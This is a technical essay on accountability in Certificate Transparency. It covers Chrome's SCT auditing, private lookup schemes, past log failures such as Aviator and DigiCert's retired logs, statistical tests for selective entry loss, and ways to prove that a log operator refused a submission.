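The rules for assigning blame have to be precise enough for a program to check. Most website certificates come from an intermediate CA, which a root CA has authorised. When a monitor finds a false certificate, for example, the blame falls on the intermediate CA if a public database lists that CA, and otherwise on the root CA for not disclosing that it had authorised the intermediate.

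Plain Certificate Transparency meets this standard only if both the monitor and the logs are honest. In the attack described earlier, a log is corrupt and the monitor cannot blame any party.

SCT auditing removes the need to trust the logs, because a browser sends the certificate and its receipts directly to the monitor. The CA's signature on the certificate is evidence against the CA, and the receipt is evidence against the log. The guarantee applies only to certificates that a browser audits.

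To recognise a false certificate, a monitor must know which certificates the domain's owner authorised. Google does not generally know this. It can establish without help that a log omitted an entry, but it would probably have to ask the owner of example.com whether a certificate for that domain was false.

Treitz and Künnemann describe Chrome's auditing as limited to users who opt in, which was true of the 2020 design but not of the current one. Their result should still apply to users with default settings, since Chrome uploads the full certificate whenever the entry is missing.

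They also tested a scheme in which browsers send monitors the tree heads they have seen instead of certificates. The monitor asks the log operator for a consistency proof between a browser's tree head and its own. If the operator cannot provide one, it has shown different histories to different readers, and the monitor can prove it. But a tree head does not contain the certificate that the browser accepted. A corrupt operator could cause the same failure while hiding a properly issued certificate, so the monitor cannot tell whether the CA also cheated.

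These results apply to a model that assumes perfect Merkle proofs, a single clock for everyone and secure connections to the logs. Tamarin checked most of the model automatically in about five hours, though three of the accountability proofs needed some manual work. The model does not cover certificate revocation.

### Checking the monitor

SCT auditing requires everyone to trust the monitor. A dishonest monitor can ignore a false certificate it receives, and nobody else can tell that it had the certificate. For Chrome, the monitor is Google, which also runs logs. Stark and Thompson discussed this in 2020, because auditing was supposed to help Chrome drop its rule that every certificate needed a receipt from a Google log. They accepted the reliance on Google because the aim was to stop CAs from depending on Google's logs to issue certificates, not to protect users against Google.

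Treitz and Künnemann sketch a way to check the monitor with another receipt. The monitor would sign a statement that it had seen a particular state of the log, and the browser could require this statement before continuing. In a dispute, the browser would give the statement to the domain's owner, who could use it to show that the monitor had failed to act. In the model, this provides accountability even if the CA, the logs and the monitor are all corrupt.

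It is far from a usable design, as Treitz and Künnemann acknowledge. Browsers would have to wait for the monitor's signature, and the domain's owner would still need a way to learn of the false certificate. Once the owner learns of it, they can identify the CA without the monitor's help. The statement is mainly useful for checking a monitoring company the owner has hired.

Their survey of browsers found auditing only in Chrome:

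| Browser | Requires receipts | Asks for inclusion proofs | Audits receipts | Log operators trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | No | A sample | 7 |
| Edge | Yes, in tests | No information | No information | No information |
| Firefox | Yes | No | No | 7 |
| Safari | Yes | No | No | 8 |
| Brave | Yes | No information | No information | 7 or 8 |

A false certificate shown only to Firefox or Safari users therefore runs no risk of an audit by the victims' browsers.

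### Can a browser ask without revealing the site?

Chrome's partial hash provides some privacy, though less than its designers intended. The hash is a 20-bit prefix with 1,048,576 possible values. If Google's list contained all 5.8 billion certificates from the 2022 count, about 5,500 would share each prefix, and the user's certificate would seem well hidden among them.

Lehmkuhl noticed that this ignores how unevenly people visit websites. In one study of web traffic, the million most popular domains accounted for over 95% of page loads. With about a million likely sites spread over about a million prefixes, Google can usually narrow a lookup to two candidate sites. DeBlasio agreed that the team had overlooked this, but he was not very worried, because lookups are rare and carry no account information, and two candidates still leave a user some deniability. He accepted, however, that the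 problem prevented Chrome from raising the sampling rate under the current scheme.

Meiklejohn and colleagues reviewed the alternatives and found serious obstacles to most of them. A proxy could hide the user's network address from the log, as long as the proxy and the log's operator did not collude. Because Google operates logs itself, it would need an outside company to run a proxy for Chrome. In 2015 Google proposed sending the question through the user's DNS resolver, the server that looks up domain names and so already knows which ones the user requests. But an audit may take place hours later, when the user is on another network with a different resolver.

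A dishonest log can also defeat some of the cryptographic schemes by creating a separate tree head for every inclusion proof. To check the proof, the browser must confirm that this tree head is consistent with one it already trusts. If it asks the log directly, the request reveals which certificate the browser is checking.

Even if a browser can look up entries with perfect privacy, it still has to report a missing one. One proposal has the browser prove that it holds a receipt for a missing entry without revealing which one. The proof took more than five seconds to produce on a laptop and was over 333 kB. Meiklejohn and colleagues rejected the proposal because the auditor would learn that a log had misbehaved but would have no certificate to investigate, and could not tell whether ten reports concerned one missing entry or ten. Chrome reveals the certificate only when its entry is missing,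 which seems a reasonable compromise because entries should seldom be missing.

The most developed alternative for the lookup is private information retrieval (PIR), which lets someone fetch a record from a database without revealing which record it was. In a simple version with four entries, a browser that wants the third sends the server encrypted copies of the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server can multiply each entry by its encrypted number and add up the results without decrypting anything. The total is an encrypted copy of the third entry, which only the browser can read. The server has to process every entry each time, because skipping one would require knowing that the browser didn't want it. PIR therefore takes a lot of computation for a database of billions of entries.

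The schemes that Meiklejohn and colleagues examined in 2022 avoided some of this overhead by using two servers with identical copies of the log. One scheme took about a second of server time to search 268 million certificates and exchanged only 6 kB of data. But the servers' operators must not collude, and somebody has to pay for the second copy and keep it synchronised. The schemes designed for certificate logs also required each certificate to contain its position in the log, which CAs could not supply without delaying issuance.

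Two years later, Cloudflare Research's *Private SCT Auditing, Revisted* (2024) found that a PIR audit could take less than a second and under 100 kB of communication, with small changes to the protocol. In *SCT Auditing*, the slides for a talk on this work, Heimberger notes that the newer static logs allow lookup of entries by position. Heimberger also describes a way to combine audits, in which the browser requests the sum of several hashes in one query and compares it with the sum it expects. The candidate schemes still had drawbacks. One had queries of only 37 kB but needed 8 MB of parameters for each client. Another stored nothing between queries, but each query took 3 MB.

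Researchers have since reduced some of this overhead. *ZipPIR* (Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum, 2026) presents a scheme that searches a 1 GB database at about 3 GB per second. An earlier scheme, SimplePIR, is faster, but each client has to store 128 MB of data and update it whenever the database changes, and a certificate log changes constantly. In ZipPIR, the server instead stores about 120 kB per client and refreshes it after each query. For a billion browsers, that would come to 120 terabytes. At 3 GB per second, one pass over the 185.6 GB of hashes from 2022 would take about a minute, so a practical system would have to search a much smaller database.

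*Distributional Private Information Retrieval*, by Lehmkuhl, Henzinger and Corrigan-Gibbs, uses the same uneven popularity that weakens Chrome's lookup. Its scheme runs faster than ordinary private information retrieval (PIR) when a few records account for most requests, and gives the same privacy, but a query may fail. Lehmkuhl had suggested to Chrome's team that PIR could allow much more frequent audits of popular sites, which might protect their visitors even from targeted attacks. Another suggestion was to audit 1 in 2,500 of the least popular 5% of page loads. This would raise the total number of audits by only about 15%, but would still do very little to catch an attack on ten people.

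No browser in Treitz and Künnemann's survey is known to use private information retrieval for auditing. DeBlasio wrote in 2024 that he still hoped to introduce it in Chrome, but saw little point unless it allowed enough audits to catch a single false certificate with high probability.

Merkle Tree Certificates may make auditing by private information retrieval (PIR) practical, since they carry their own proof of inclusion and need no such audit. Transparency.dev Summit's *SCT Auditing Revisited* (2024) estimates that fewer than 0.1% of connections would still need one. These would mostly involve sites that had to get a conventional certificate in a hurry, for instance after registering a new domain or forgetting a renewal. Cloudflare Research calculates that a thousandfold reduction in audits would make PIR practical. Browsers would then need to audit nearly all of the remaining connections,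 because an attacker with a colluding log would also use a conventional certificate.

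## How often have logs delayed or lost entries, and can a fault be told from intent?

Certificate logs have broken their promises about once a year, and wherever anyone established a cause, it was a technical fault or an overstretched operator. In October 2025 Ayer presented a tally of 23 log failures from 2016 to 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log:

| Failure | Number | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
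| Receipt issued, entry never included | 6 | 6 |
| Entry included after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| Outage lasting several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| Data loss | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Signing key compromised | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows cover the 11 broken promises. The tally isn't enough to calculate a failure rate per log, because it counts incidents, some of which affected several logs, and doesn't include the total number of logs in operation. It also includes only failures that somebody noticed.

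Ayer attributes six failures to issuing receipts before adding entries. Four more have no known cause, but he thinks they probably happened the same way. Those ten failures account for all but one of the 11 broken promises, and the other came from database corruption in 2024. Ayer also attributes six failures to storing the log in a database, two to configuration mistakes and two to cosmic rays, particles that can flip a bit in a computer's memory. The last three came from manual administration, an operator with too few resources and a security breach.

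He estimates that three design changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. The first is to add each entry before issuing its receipt. The second is to keep the entries in numbered files that never change. Log entries never need to be updated or deleted, so a database only adds ways to fail. The third is to use software that tolerates mistakes in its configuration. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log, and in 2020 another connected a test log to the live system's data. Both mistakes produced inconsistent tree heads. Sunlight, the newer log software, has a lock that detects a reused key and stops two programs from writing to the same log.

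### Aviator, October 2016

On 16 October 2016, Google's automated monitoring found that Aviator, one of the company's own logs, was falling behind. Hadfield (2016) published the details five days later in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*. The delay had risen over three days from its usual hour and a half to 26.2 hours, exceeding the 24-hour limit. A few high-volume clients had created most of the backlog in six hours, and the log's protection against flooding had not switched on when expected. Ben Laurie confirmed that the clients were backfilling, which means submitting large numbers of existing certificates at once.

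Aviator's signer, the program that added waiting entries to the tree and signed the result, missed the deadline on five consecutive runs. The ranges in Hadfield's report add up to about 182,500 late entries, which the log signed over just more than six hours. Google's engineers stopped accepting draft certificates for an hour and finished ones for almost five hours, without announcing it. Hadfield describes the closure as an attempt to avoid a violation, but the first late tree head is dated two hours before it began.

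Chrome's team, which was separate from the team running Aviator, asked the mailing list what to do. Laurie complained that nobody could comply with the policy. A log that receives valid certificates faster than it can process them must either fall behind or turn some away, and he believed both were violations. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome replied that a log could turn submissions away for a while and still meet the required 99% availability. Ayer thought turning them away was safer, because browsers reject a certificate without receipts but accept one whose entry is late, which leaves the domain's owner less time to respond. Brian Smith favoured removing Aviator, partly to find out, before logging became essential, whether the web could cope with losing a Google log.

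In November, Sleevi (2016) announced in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that one missed deadline did not justify disqualifying Aviator. Google still agreed to close the log to new entries, to address the suspicion that Chrome was favouring a Google log. Under the timetable in Paul (2016), Aviator would stop accepting certificates on 29 November and keep signing for another 24 hours so that it could honour its last receipts. Existing receipts remained valid.

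### DigiCert, March 2025

Google emailed DigiCert on 17 March 2025 to say that DigiCert's logs were missing deadlines. According to the incident report in Blevins (2025), *DigiCert working to address log issues*, the message took 19 hours to reach the engineers responsible, who replied that evening that they had noticed no major problem. From 19 March, the servers for two logs, Sphinx2025h1 and Wyvern2025h1, crashed repeatedly. For a week, staff restarted them and unblocked their database connections, but the errors returned.

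Part of the load came from a submitter whom DigiCert did not identify. Around 19 March, requests to log finished certificates rose 12-fold at Wyvern and ninefold at Sphinx, and DigiCert had set no limit on them. DigiCert twice raised the storage speed for Wyvern's database, but the second increase had no effect because the machine was too small to use it. An early analysis also mentioned an unknown trigger that made a server open too many database connections at once, but the final report gave insufficient capacity as the cause.

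Browser audits supplied some of the evidence. On 27 March, Joe DeBlasio wrote that Chrome was regularly receiving reports of violations from both logs, and asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates. The logs closed to public certificates that day, but the audits kept finding valid receipts with no matching log entry. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced on 31 March that Chrome would retire both logs from 14 April, four weeks after Google's first email. By DigiCert's own account, the logs had missed deadlines by several days.

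Ayer does not name the logs in his tally. He counts all five cases of late inclusion as nonfatal, so he probably classed Sphinx and Wyvern under a 2025 outage that affected two logs. The boundary between a late entry and an outage is therefore somewhat arbitrary.

Another DigiCert log, Nessie2025, had entries in its database that had not reached the tree after several days. Its monitoring sent alerts from 20 March, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership. Chrome retired that log in April too, as *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* records. DigiCert had warned that Yeti2025, which ran similar code, might fail in the same way. In July, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced that log's retirement after unrecoverable errors.

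### Receipts that StartCom never honoured

StartCom, a CA that also ran a log, lost some entries altogether. On 12 December 2017, Sleevi (2017) reported in *StartCom Log misbehaving* that Google had been checking whether receipts presented by websites and certificates matched log entries. Some of StartCom's receipts had no entry. Other entries had appeared long after the deadline, and Sleevi found this retroactive logging troubling because StartCom had not reported any incident.

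Cloudflare and Ayer also checked the log independently. Cloudflare had submitted 2,170 certificate chains to it in just under three weeks and kept the receipts, and two of the chains had no entry. Ayer tested every receipt embedded in a publicly logged certificate and found 85 that StartCom had failed to honour.

Ayer's method gives monitors some of the receipts they otherwise lack. A finished certificate carries receipts from several logs, and anyone can submit it to another log. A monitor can read the receipts in that log and look for the matching entries in the logs that signed them. The method needs no help from browsers, but it misses any certificate that nobody submits again after the CA has finished it, and a CA colluding with a log would have good reason not to resubmit one.

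StartCom decided the same day to close the log to submissions after 24 hours. Ten days later its staff were still investigating, and the discussion ends without an explanation.

Sectigo found the cause when its log Mammoth 2024H1 lost entries. Ibarra Lopez (2024) reports in *Announcing the retirement of Sectigo Mammoth 2024 H1 Log* that on 9 January 2024 Chrome's monitoring found several receipts past their deadline, including two with no entry. Sectigo discovered that a shortage of disk space had corrupted the database, and confirmed two days later that it could not recover. Chrome retired the log from 29 January. Matt Palmer replied that, as he understood it, the log might have lost other entries, and nobody could know which or how many.

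### Incidents since the tally

The incidents since October 2025 have been less serious. TrustAsia, a Chinese CA, suspended submissions to its log hetu2027 in December while it investigated a fault. In Yang (2025), *TrustAsia CT log hetu2027 suspending submissions certificate*, TrustAsia reported on 25 December that it had found the cause and was gradually reopening the log, and on 1 January 2026 that it had so far found no corruption in the tree.

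The missed deadline of May 2026 was discovered only because Ayer audits the timestamps of entries, which he had started doing to catch backdated receipts. The operator disputed that it had missed a deadline, because it had sent no receipts. The delay was short, and the outage at Valsorda's log that August broke no promises.

### How monitors find faults, and what Chrome does about them

Chrome's compliance monitor, which Acer calls Monologue, publishes availability figures daily. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling incidents found by the monitor or by browser audits, and aim to respond within 24 hours. The engineer in charge first checks whether the fault is in the log or in the monitoring, then may contact the operator, open a public discussion and eventually propose retiring the log.

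Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* also calls for operators to accept certificates issued under the Merge Delay Monitor Root. Google can issue test certificates under this root, submit them and measure how long each takes to appear in the log. This is a good way to find a slow log but a poor way to find one that omits entries selectively, because the root identifies the test certificates. A dishonest operator could add all of them promptly while dropping someone else's certificates.

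Independent monitors mainly check a log's contents. SSLMate, Ayer's company, requests a tree head from every log every five minutes, downloads the entries and hashes them to check that they produce the signed root. It reports faults to Apple and Chrome and publishes a feed of errors for each log. Ayer writes on agwa.name that its monitor has detected misbehaviour that other monitors missed. But SSLMate submits no certificates of its own, so its error feed cannot show that a log is refusing submissions.

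Chrome's main sanction is to retire a log, after which it stops counting the log's new receipts. It still counts older receipts embedded in a certificate towards the required number if the certificate also has a receipt from a log in good standing. Websites using those certificates therefore keep working, and Chrome has some assurance that another log holds the certificate even if the retired one lost it. But Let's Encrypt notes that distrusting a log disrupts everyone who depends on it and leaves fewer logs for everyone else.

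Chrome's stated policy does not depend on establishing intent. In 2020 attackers may have obtained a DigiCert log's signing key. O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, wrote that Chrome could not distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour and treated nearly every log incident as intentional. Chrome's guide to the log life cycle gives the same reason for retiring a log after serious or sustained violations.

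In practice, Chrome has been more lenient with logs that caught up. None of the five late-inclusion failures in Ayer's tally was fatal to the log, while all six cases of missing entries were. Tom Ritter had suggested a similar distinction during the Aviator discussion, where he would have forgiven a log that fell behind and recovered, but not one with a bug that left entries out until someone happened to notice. In October 2025, *Update to Chrome's CT Log Policy* (DeBlasio, 2025) announced that the policy now gave some insight into how Chrome judges the severity of an incident.

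A rule based on outcome is easier to apply than one based on intent, but it favours an operator that deliberately delays an entry. The operator can add the entry once the delay has served its purpose, then ask to be treated like the operator of an overloaded log. Even having a log retired need not end an operator's involvement. When Sleevi proposed disqualifying StartCom's log, he added that the company was welcome to run another.

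### Has anyone shown that an omission was deliberate?

No omission in these records has been shown to be deliberate. Ayer does not list deliberate omission as a root cause. The reports on Aviator, Mammoth and the DigiCert logs attribute the failures to heavy load, a full disk, undersized machines and slow staff.

This is only weak evidence that deliberate omission has never happened. Most of the explanations come from the operators, and outsiders could not inspect the databases. Four failures in the tally have no known cause, and StartCom had not given a cause when the discussion of its log ended. A deliberate omission at a large CA's log would surprise me more than another full disk, but the public evidence would look much the same in both cases.

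An operator that wanted to suppress one client's entries could wait for a surge in traffic, or cause one, since anyone can submit certificates in bulk. It would issue receipts to everyone, then leave the client's entries at the back of the queue, or delete them and report a corrupted database. Outsiders would find receipts without entries, as they did with Mammoth. Logs need not add entries in chronological order, so the order of the entries would not expose the operator. The queue and the server's internal records might, but the operator holds those and writes the incident report.

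An operator may be able to delay one client's entries selectively without breaking a promise. With a 24-hour limit, it can hold that client's entry for 23 hours while adding everyone else's within minutes.

### A test for selective loss

If an operator repeatedly drops one client's entries, that client may lose more entries than its share of the traffic would predict. Suppose a log loses 20 entries, and one client accounts for 10% of the traffic. We would expect two of the lost entries to be that client's, but nine are.

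If each loss were independent and equally likely to fall on any entry, the chance of exactly k losses falling on this client would be

C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 lost entries. Adding this up for every k from nine to 20 gives 0.00006, or about 6 in 100,000. If the log has ten clients of equal size and nobody singled one out beforehand, the chance that at least one of them would do this badly is up to ten times higher, or about 6 in 10,000. That is still very unlikely to be luck.

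But logs rarely lose entries independently. A crash or a failed write can destroy a group of entries that arrived together, and a client that renews its certificates in bulk may have sent them all. Suppose the 20 losses were four batches of five, each from a single client. The client would then lose at least nine entries if two or more of the batches were its own. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9^4 − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9^3, or about 5%, nearly 900 times higher than if the losses were independent. With two batches of ten, it rises to 19%.

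The client's share of traffic also has to be measured over the hours when the log was failing. A client that normally sends 10% of submissions might have sent 40% during those hours, perhaps because its own bulk upload caused the failure. Its expected number of losses would then be eight of the 20, and the chance of nine or more would be about 40%, even if losses were independent. The clients that flooded Aviator may well have submitted a large share of its late entries simply because they sent so much of the traffic at the time.

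The timestamps on the receipts can help separate these explanations. If the client's nine missing entries all date from the same second, a single failed write could have destroyed them. If they are spread over several weeks, and other clients' entries from just before and after each one survived, an accident is much harder to believe. To check this, an investigator would need the receipts for the missing entries and the other clients' surviving entries, which are in the public log.

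The known lost entries are a biased sample because they depend on who checked and where. Cloudflare found two of StartCom's lost entries because it had kept its own receipts, and Ayer found 85 by looking elsewhere. A client that checks every receipt will report more losses than one that checks none, even if the log loses both clients' entries at the same rate. To compare clients fairly, an investigator would have to collect receipts from all of them or test a random sample from each.

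The test is also of little use against collusion. A client that wants its entries hidden will not report them as lost, so a log that hides them may appear to lose fewer of that client's entries than of other clients'. The test is also weak when an operator hides only one record, because that produces only one loss. In the hypothetical case of the misdirected payment, if the client had 10% of the traffic, a single random loss would have a one-in-ten chance of being one of its records, so the missing record would not prove intent.

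The count of losses excludes refused entries, because the log issues no receipt for them. If the operator had refused the client's nine submissions instead of accepting and losing them, the count would show 11 losses, none of them the client's. With an honest operator, that result would occur 31% of the time.

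## Can a refusal to accept an entry be proved?

An operator that refuses a submission signs nothing, so it breaks no signed promise, and an outsider cannot tell the refused submission from one that nobody sent. Suppose the bank in the misdirected payment example sends its record of the payment to the company's log, gets no answer and complains to the client's insurer. The insurer finds no such entry in the log, but it would also find none if the bank had forgotten to send the record, if a network fault had stopped it, or if the bank had invented the complaint.

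*A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Wanner, Chuat and Perrig, 2020) points out that a refusal to accept an entry is hard to prove and that reporting it to a third party has privacy implications. For instance, the bank would have to show the insurer a customer's payment.

### Proof and suspicion

Researchers in distributed computing faced the same problem in networks of computers that do not trust one another. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which every computer, or node, keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. Other nodes fetch that log and replay it through a reference copy of the software to check that the node behaved correctly.

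One toy protocol, in which each server has ten units of storage to lend, illustrates the limits of proving a server's faults. A server might lend eight units to one client and five to another before either has returned anything. Each grant looks correct to the client that received it, but the two clients can prove the fault to anyone by comparing their grants. The server might instead ignore a request that it had enough storage to meet. The client can't prove this fault, because it holds only its own request, which it could have written without sending.

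PeerReview has two verdicts. A node is exposed when another node has proof of its misconduct, and suspected when it has not acknowledged a message. Exposure is permanent because anyone can check the evidence at any time, but suspicion ends as soon as the node acknowledges the message, since a slow network might have caused the silence. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that their system can never expose a node that ignores some messages but sends no wrong ones.

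*The Fault Detection Problem*, by Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, generalizes this distinction by classifying faults according to the facts an investigator needs. For a commission fault, the messages that nodes sent are enough to show that somebody broke the protocol. For an omission fault, the investigator must also know that a node did not send or receive some message. An omission fault has no self-contained proof, because the missing message could still arrive and show that the suspicion was groundless.

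Under this classification, a broken promise is a commission fault, because an honest operator would never sign both the receipt and the later tree head. After a refusal, the submitter has no receipt to compare with the tree head.

The insurer is in a worse position than the bank, which at least knows that it sent the record. The insurer has a complaint from one party and silence or a denial from the other, which resembles what Haeberlen and Kuznetsov call an ambiguous fault. In their example, two nodes each send a number between 1 and 10 to a third node, which reports the sum as 23. Whoever receives the 23 knows that something is wrong but can't tell whether the fault lies with the node that did the adding or with one of the other two. They prove that no detection method can reliably identify the faulty node from evidence like this.

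Detecting omissions also takes more work than detecting commission faults. Suppose a network has ten nodes, up to five of which may be faulty. In the worst case, even the most efficient method requires the honest nodes to send seven messages for every message in the original protocol to detect commission faults, and 19 to detect omission faults. If the honest nodes must also agree on which nodes they suspect, commission faults still require seven messages, but omission faults require 81, because a late message can clear a suspect at any time and every honest node has to learn of it.

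These results assume that a message can take any length of time to arrive. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that if everyone knows the maximum time for a message and its reply, observers can establish an omission in finite time and suspect the culprit permanently. Certificate logs have no such limit. RFC 9162 sets a deadline for adding an entry once the operator has accepted it, but none for answering a submission.

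### Exchanging an entry for a receipt

No protocol between only the submitter and the operator can ensure that the submitter gets a receipt whenever the operator gets an entry. Cryptographers call this fair exchange, and have proved that two parties cannot achieve it on their own.

Micali's *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties* explains the difficulty using certified email, where Alice wants a receipt from Bob for her message. By the end, Bob should have the message and Alice the receipt. But messages travel one at a time, so one of them gets what they want first and, if dishonest, can stop there.

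In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner set out a 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi that no exchange protocol between only two parties can be fair. Suppose a fair protocol exists, and A first has enough information to obtain B's item after round n. B will take part in round n only if it obtained A's item in an earlier round. But A did not yet have B's item then, so B could have stopped, and the protocol was not fair.

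Deadlines do not remove this obstacle. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) prove that even in a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time, fair exchange requires a participant that all the others trust in advance. Deadlines are also hard to enforce on the open internet because, as Pagnia and colleagues observe, only the recipient knows when an item arrived. An operator that had to answer within a minute could say that the submission arrived too late, and even a trusted third party could not tell whether this was true.

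Micali's solution uses a third party, which he calls the post office, that steps in only when something goes wrong. Applied to the bank and the log, it would work like this:

1. The bank encrypts its record so that only the post office can read it, and sends the result to the operator.
2. The operator signs the encrypted record and returns the signature as a receipt.
3. The bank sends the operator the readable record.
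4. If the bank skips step 3, the operator takes the encrypted record and its own signature to the post office, which decrypts the record for the operator and forwards the signature to the bank.

The operator has to commit itself before it can read the record. This prevents it from reading an embarrassing record and then claiming that the record never arrived.

But a fair exchange may also end with both sides getting nothing. Micali's definition expressly rules out forcing an exchange on an unwilling party. An operator that declines to sign in step 2 never learns the record's contents. This outcome is fair under the protocol, although the bank still has no entry in the log.

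### What an operator may refuse

An operator that had to accept every entry could not run a useful log for long. Trillian's guide to transparent logging distinguishes read-transparent logs, where anyone can read the entries and ask for proofs, from write-transparent logs, where anyone can also submit entries and get a proof or a promise in return. The proofs described earlier all concern reading.

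The guide's example of a fully open log is a site where anybody can post any text. People could flood it with entries or upload material that is illegal to distribute in some countries. The operator could later replace an unlawful entry with its hash without breaking the tree, but everyone who monitors the log would notice the substitution. Screening submissions beforehand is much easier. The guide recommends checking that each entry has the right format and a signature from an approved key. It also recommends leniency about format, because the purpose of a log is to show what people issue, not to police it. For example, a malformed certificate is worth recording if some browsers might accept it.

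Limited capacity is another good reason to refuse an entry. The same guide says that making a promise the operator can't keep may be worse than rejecting the submission. Sectigo's experience with Sabre supports this.

RFC 9162 divides its admission rules into two groups. Under the minimum acceptance criteria, an operator must reject a certificate unless it comes with a properly ordered chain of CA certificates leading to an issuer that the log accepts. With these rules, every entry is attributable to somebody and monitors know what to expect. Under the discretionary criteria, the operator decides whether to accept certificates that meet the minimum but are expired, revoked, not yet valid or badly encoded. It may also limit the length of the chain.

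Under RFC 9162, an operator "SHOULD" accept whatever meets its criteria. In internet standards, "SHOULD", unlike "MUST", allows exceptions for good reason, so an operator that refuses a valid certificate has not clearly violated the specification.

Chrome's log policy limits the grounds on which an operator can refuse a certificate. It expects operators to accept certificates from every CA that Chrome trusts by default. An operator that wants to accept fewer CAs must say so and explain why when it applies, and Chrome may reject the log because of the shorter list. Operators may also refuse expired or revoked certificates, for example to avoid receiving every existing expired certificate at once. Each log covers only certificates that expire within a stated range of dates, which keeps its size manageable and gives the operator another objective ground for refusal.

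Chrome can remove a log at any time and for any reason, so a CA complaining about refusals only needs to convince Chrome's staff, not produce evidence that would convince a third party. PeerReview handles silent nodes similarly. Honest nodes stop communicating with a suspected node until it answers. This sanction requires only suspicion, but someone still has to supply grounds for it.

### Published rules and signed refusals

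A refusal counts as a fault only if it breaks a clear admission rule. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. Other users can expose a freeloader who contributes nothing only if the rules set a minimum above zero. Similarly, an operator that reserves the right to reject "unsuitable" records has promised almost nothing, but others can test a promise to accept any payment record signed by a licensed bank.

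The rules are useful as evidence only if the operator dates and signs them. RFC 9162 requires each certificate log to supply its list of accepted issuers on request, but the operator doesn't sign the list. The encrypted connection assures the person who downloads the list that it came from the log, but they can't prove that to anyone else. An operator could remove a CA from the list, reject its certificates for a day and then restore it, and the CA's only evidence would be its own unsigned copy of the shortened list.

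Refusals are also hard to prove because the error messages are unsigned. RFC 9162 defines standard error codes, such as "unknownAnchor" for an unaccepted issuer and "shutdown" for a log that has closed. Under the specification, clients should treat a 503 error ("service unavailable") as temporary and may try again later. An operator could return that error to one client indefinitely, and the client's software would treat each refusal as a temporary fault.

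An operator could sign a refusal that contains a hash of the submission, the time and the reason. This would prove that the submission arrived and that the operator turned it away, neither of which an outsider can otherwise verify. If the stated reason were an unaccepted issuer, but the operator's signed list of accepted issuers for that day included the issuer, the two documents would contradict each other, and the refusal would be a commission fault as provable as a broken promise.

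Some reasons for refusing an entry are easier to check than others. If an operator says it was overloaded, outsiders can't measure the load on its servers, but they can use the log's timestamps to count the other entries it accepted in the same minute. If it accepted 5,000 from everyone else and refused all 12 from one client, the claim is doubtful, though it might still be true if that client's requests all went to a broken machine. To make refusals based on rate limits easier to check, clients could number, date and sign their submissions. An operator with a limit of 100 a minute could then justify a refusal by producing 101 submissions that the client had signed within one minute.

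Signing every refusal burdens an operator during an attack, when it may be rejecting thousands of junk submissions a second. It could reasonably sign refusals only for registered clients.

A dishonest operator can still decline to sign the refusal. The bank would then have neither a receipt nor a refusal, and the insurer would know no more than before. If a rule requires the operator to answer every submission with a signed receipt or a signed refusal, failing to answer is itself a breach. The submitter then no longer has to argue about whether the operator had a good reason, but it still has to show that it made the submission.

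### Submitting through a relay

A third party that forwards the submission can attest to the refusal. PeerReview has a procedure for this called a send challenge. When a node gets no acknowledgement, it passes its signed message to the unresponsive node's witnesses, a group of other nodes responsible for checking it. (These witnesses do far more than the ones that countersign tree heads.) The witnesses check the signature, forward the message and wait. If the node acknowledges the message, the challenge is resolved. If it doesn't, the witnesses list it as suspected, and other nodes can fetch the challenge and send it to the suspect themselves.

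In the bank's case, a relay's signed statement would prove that the relay claims to have forwarded the record at a certain time and received no answer. An insurer that trusts the relay would know that the bank submitted the record, but could not be certain that the record reached the operator. If five relays on separate networks all received no answer while the log kept accepting entries from others, a network fault would be an unlikely explanation.

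PeerReview's guarantee requires at least one honest node among the suspect and those assigned to check it. If every relay colludes with the operator, they can all ignore the challenge. Relays that collude with the submitter could make a false accusation, but an honest operator can clear itself by answering. In a log with admission rules, the answer might have to be a signed refusal, since an operator shouldn't have to accept an invalid record to clear itself.

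A dishonest operator can also exploit this by ignoring a client's submissions and accepting only those that come back through a relay. Each acceptance clears the suspicion, and the operator appears merely to have been slow. A client that persists gets its record into the log, which is most of what it wanted, but a busy client may not follow up on every missing acknowledgement. Relays could make this tactic riskier by publishing how often each operator answers only after a challenge. In PeerReview, suspicions lapse once nodes discard their old records, typically after some months, but proof of misconduct remains valid.

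If every submission went through a relay, there would be no direct submissions for the operator to ignore. But Micali notes that a third party handling all the traffic must run around the clock, becomes a bottleneck, and may be liable for anything it loses. For these reasons, he proposed a post office that acts only in disputes. The relay could also fail to forward an entry.

### Submitting only a hash

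An operator can't single out a record about a client it favours if it can't tell which record that is. The bank could submit a hash of the record and keep the record itself, or store it elsewhere. Trillian's guide suggests logging hashes when the content is very large or not suitable for full public access. Hashing also reduces the problem of unlawful content, because readers can't recover a text or an image from its hash.

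A hashed submission doesn't prove that a refusal took place, but it limits the operator's choice. To keep out one awkward record, the operator has to refuse others too, which makes the refusals easier to notice.

The hash alone may not hide much. In the misdirected payment example, the company's own agent made the payment, so the company knows the amount, the date and both accounts. If the bank's records follow a standard format, the company can write out the record it expects, hash it and watch for a match. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. The company also knows when the payment took place, so if the bank submits each hash within a minute of the payment, the company can refuse everything the bank sends in that minute. The bank would do better to submit the hashes in batches, in random order, some hours later.

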